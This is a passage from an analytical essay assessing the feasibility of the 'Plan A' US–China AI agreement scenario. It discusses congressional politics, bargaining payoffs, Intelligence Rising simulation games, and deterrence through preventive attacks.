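His second objection is to the terms. Plan A attracts China by letting Chinese companies learn American methods and catch up, which is what Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Even if both governments feared AI and fully trusted the inspections, they might not find a division of the benefits that both would accept.

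The objection about political systems is stronger for the United States than for China, at least at the signing stage, because few Chinese institutions could stop Xi if he wanted the deal. The second objection doesn't depend on domestic politics, because two unified governments could still disagree about who gets what.

The least realistic part of Plan A may be its starting point, a president who takes office willing to spend enormous political capital on a deal with China. As of August 2026, only Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna among the potential candidates for 2028 had supported even a pause in building data centres, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Plan A could also disappoint voters who want such a pause, because it involves building many more data centres under supervision, including American ones in Mongolia. A politician who won by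 opposing data centres would have trouble justifying this construction.

Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as having governments notify each other about large projects, inspect a few civilian data centres and test for specific dangers. He wants domestic laws that could survive a change of leader, and treats a full agreement as a distant possibility. Baker recommends similar preparation, based on the history of nuclear inspections. Friedman's approach would require much less of any one president, but it might be too slow if Kokotajlo is right that AI could fully automate its own research by the end of 2028.

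### How the plan's authors answer

Plan A deliberately makes the United States "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", as Alexander writes, while its rivals have to behave believably. The scenario is meant to show what good decisions could achieve, and it would show very little if Congress blocked the plan at the start. That is a fair answer to anyone who reads Plan A as a forecast, but it doesn't explain how an American president would get the plan approved.

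The authors also expect the leading AI companies to resist Plan A and to find public-spirited reasons for doing so. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes their argument that anyone worried about losing control of AI, or about concentrated power, should prefer Plan A to the present course, "except for the people in whom the power would concentrate by default".

But that exception could include the American president, whose signature the plan needs most. If AI would let a president dominate domestic opponents, as Davidson and colleagues fear, then the president is one of the people in whom power might concentrate. Kokotajlo says in his interview that nuclear weapons are not much use in domestic politics, whereas superintelligence would be "extremely effective" there, so many Americans should want a deal. That might be reason enough for many Americans, but a president who hoped to use superintelligence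 against them would not want a deal.

A day after the scenario appeared, the AI Futures Project published *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which acknowledges that this work is unfinished. It asks for better proposals on American governance, including a regulator that companies could not capture and that existing powerful groups would have reason to support. It also asks how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal, whether an easier version could keep many of the benefits, and how often past agreements have broken down. "We're much more knowledgeable about AI than the politics of AI," it says. The post expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars' worth of pressure on governments to avoid regulation, while the public demands more of it. Those pressures would fall on legislators and regulators as well as the president.

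### Would both sides ever want a deal at the same time?

In the scenario, China joins the agreement because it expects to lose. The forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China's leaders would expect this. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists the many industries in which China leads, from batteries to industrial robots. A confident government might not believe that such a short lag would be fatal, even if it were.

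Kokotajlo concedes in reply that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more. That is true, but it does not guarantee a moment when both want to sign. In the running case, where the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the agreement is worth 1, a ruler who values victory at 2.25 refuses to sign with a 60 per cent chance of winning. The same kind of ruler on the other side, with a 40 per cent chance, would sign. If their chances became equal, each would get

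0.8 × (0.5 × 2.25 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.8 × 1.275 = 1.02

and both would narrowly refuse. Two unbiased governments with equal chances would get only 0.72 from racing, so both would sign. Kokotajlo's reply therefore works much better for governments that pursue the national interest than for rulers who want a private prize.

The essay mainly criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. The plan lets each country wreck much of the other's economy, but leaves the two presidents to bargain over what AI research to permit. A treaty normally narrows what its members can threaten each other over. Kokotajlo answers that he would welcome a better structure, and that even unstructured bargaining with open research would be safer than today's race.

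This weakness is more serious when leaders change. In the comments, the essay's author imagines Chinese officials worrying that an unstable American president might trigger the destruction of the data centres for unrelated reasons. Each government would be risking its economy on the other country's future leaders as well as its current one. Fixed rules, and a requirement that several officials approve any seizure of a data centre, would reduce that risk.

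The United States and China might also cooperate at the expense of their own citizens. Plan A would give inspectors physical access to most AI computing and rely on separate privacy rules to protect users. A commenter asks why China would choose this over the same plan without the privacy rules. Both governments might prefer the version without them, and ordinary people would not be represented in the negotiations. Kokotajlo agrees that the two countries could start with Plan A and switch to something more authoritarian, but says the same is true of the other proposed plans. He would also accept a version that kept far more AI use private.

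### Games in which companies have their own players

Role-playing games can show what happens when several people make the decisions. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and decides what AI research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then works out the results and tells the players what has happened.

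An earlier version of the game, described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), also divided the teams into separate roles. One player was China's president and another its defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. This design allows members of the same government to disagree, which a model with one player per country does not.

In the games, companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own work. Governments were slow to respond, and safety policies they adopted early sometimes lost support in later turns. In a large minority of games, the race became a direct contest between states, which often required them to nationalise companies. This supports a reader's argument, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, that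 a government frightened enough to negotiate with China would probably take over its own AI companies first, whereas Plan A leaves them in private hands.

Some results from the games support treating countries as single players. The teams playing the Chinese government and Chinese companies often sat together and planned their moves jointly without being told to. Players acting as American officials spent the early turns trying to persuade American companies to join them, and the world usually split into two national blocs. In the United States, though, elections could disrupt long-term policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that AI decided a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end, which is later than Plan A would need.

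The games give less reason for hope about treaties than Plan A does. Agreements negotiated in the last few turns often failed, and players sometimes cheated and ended up in a cyber or military conflict. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the final AI system was safe.

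The games also cast doubt on the widening lead in the model by Amadori and his co-authors. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, for example after a research breakthrough was published. Theft of models and research secrets was also one of the most common events. If published research and spying keep rivals close together, a permanent winner is less likely. But teams stayed close partly because the rules limited AI to a few levels and let facilitators introduce breakthroughs that every team could use.

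These findings are impressions from a teaching exercise more than experimental results. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and helped to write the paper. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The people playing presidents did not risk losing office and had no donors to please. The facilitators also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

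Congress and the voters had no team of their own. The designers had tried adding other players in early trials, but found that those without advanced AI or direct power to regulate it had few moves and little influence on the result. That may be a good reason to leave a small country out of a game about building AI, but it doesn't justify leaving the Senate out of a study of treaties, because senators can vote against a treaty without having advanced AI.

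### When leaders, companies and ratifiers decide separately

The prediction that countries will race without an agreement holds up well. Private ambition makes some rulers keener to race, and companies can start without waiting for a government's decision and continue unless somebody stops them. Middle powers also remain dependent on the superpowers. They can lobby a superpower's generals and companies as well as its president, but a friendly president's promise might not bind the next president or the company that controls the AI.

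The effect on the prediction of a preventive attack is harder to determine. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks this claim into separate steps and questions. Take a country with a 10 per cent chance of winning, for which staying in the race is worth 0.336 in the running case. Suppose an attack has an even chance of stopping the rival's programme, an outcome worth 0.6, and otherwise leads to a war worth nothing. Attacking is then worth 0.3, less than staying in the race, so the nation should hold back. For a ruler to whom defeat is worth nothing, staying in the race is worth only 0.12, so the ruler attacks. Generals might prevent the attack because they doubted it would work, or they might be the ones demanding it. A model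 with one player per country cannot distinguish these cases.

The prediction that one superpower will dominate the world is incomplete even if AI proves as powerful as the model assumes, because it does not specify who inside that country would control the winning system. If the president and the company's chief executive both tried to control it, they could end up fighting each other after their country had won the race.

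Divided governments are a much bigger problem for Plan A's timetable than for its technical proposals. A method for counting chips works the same way whoever orders the count. But Friedman says the plan goes from early prototypes to monitoring around 99 per cent of the world's AI computing in about three years. A delay in Congress, a court case or a change of president could use up most of that time.

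Kokotajlo himself now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones, he expects this to slow both countries. Washington could begin without China's consent, but the president would still need Congress and would have to defeat the argument that regulation would let China win. If the law passed and lasted through an election, it would show Beijing more convincingly than any signature that the United States could keep its side of a deal.
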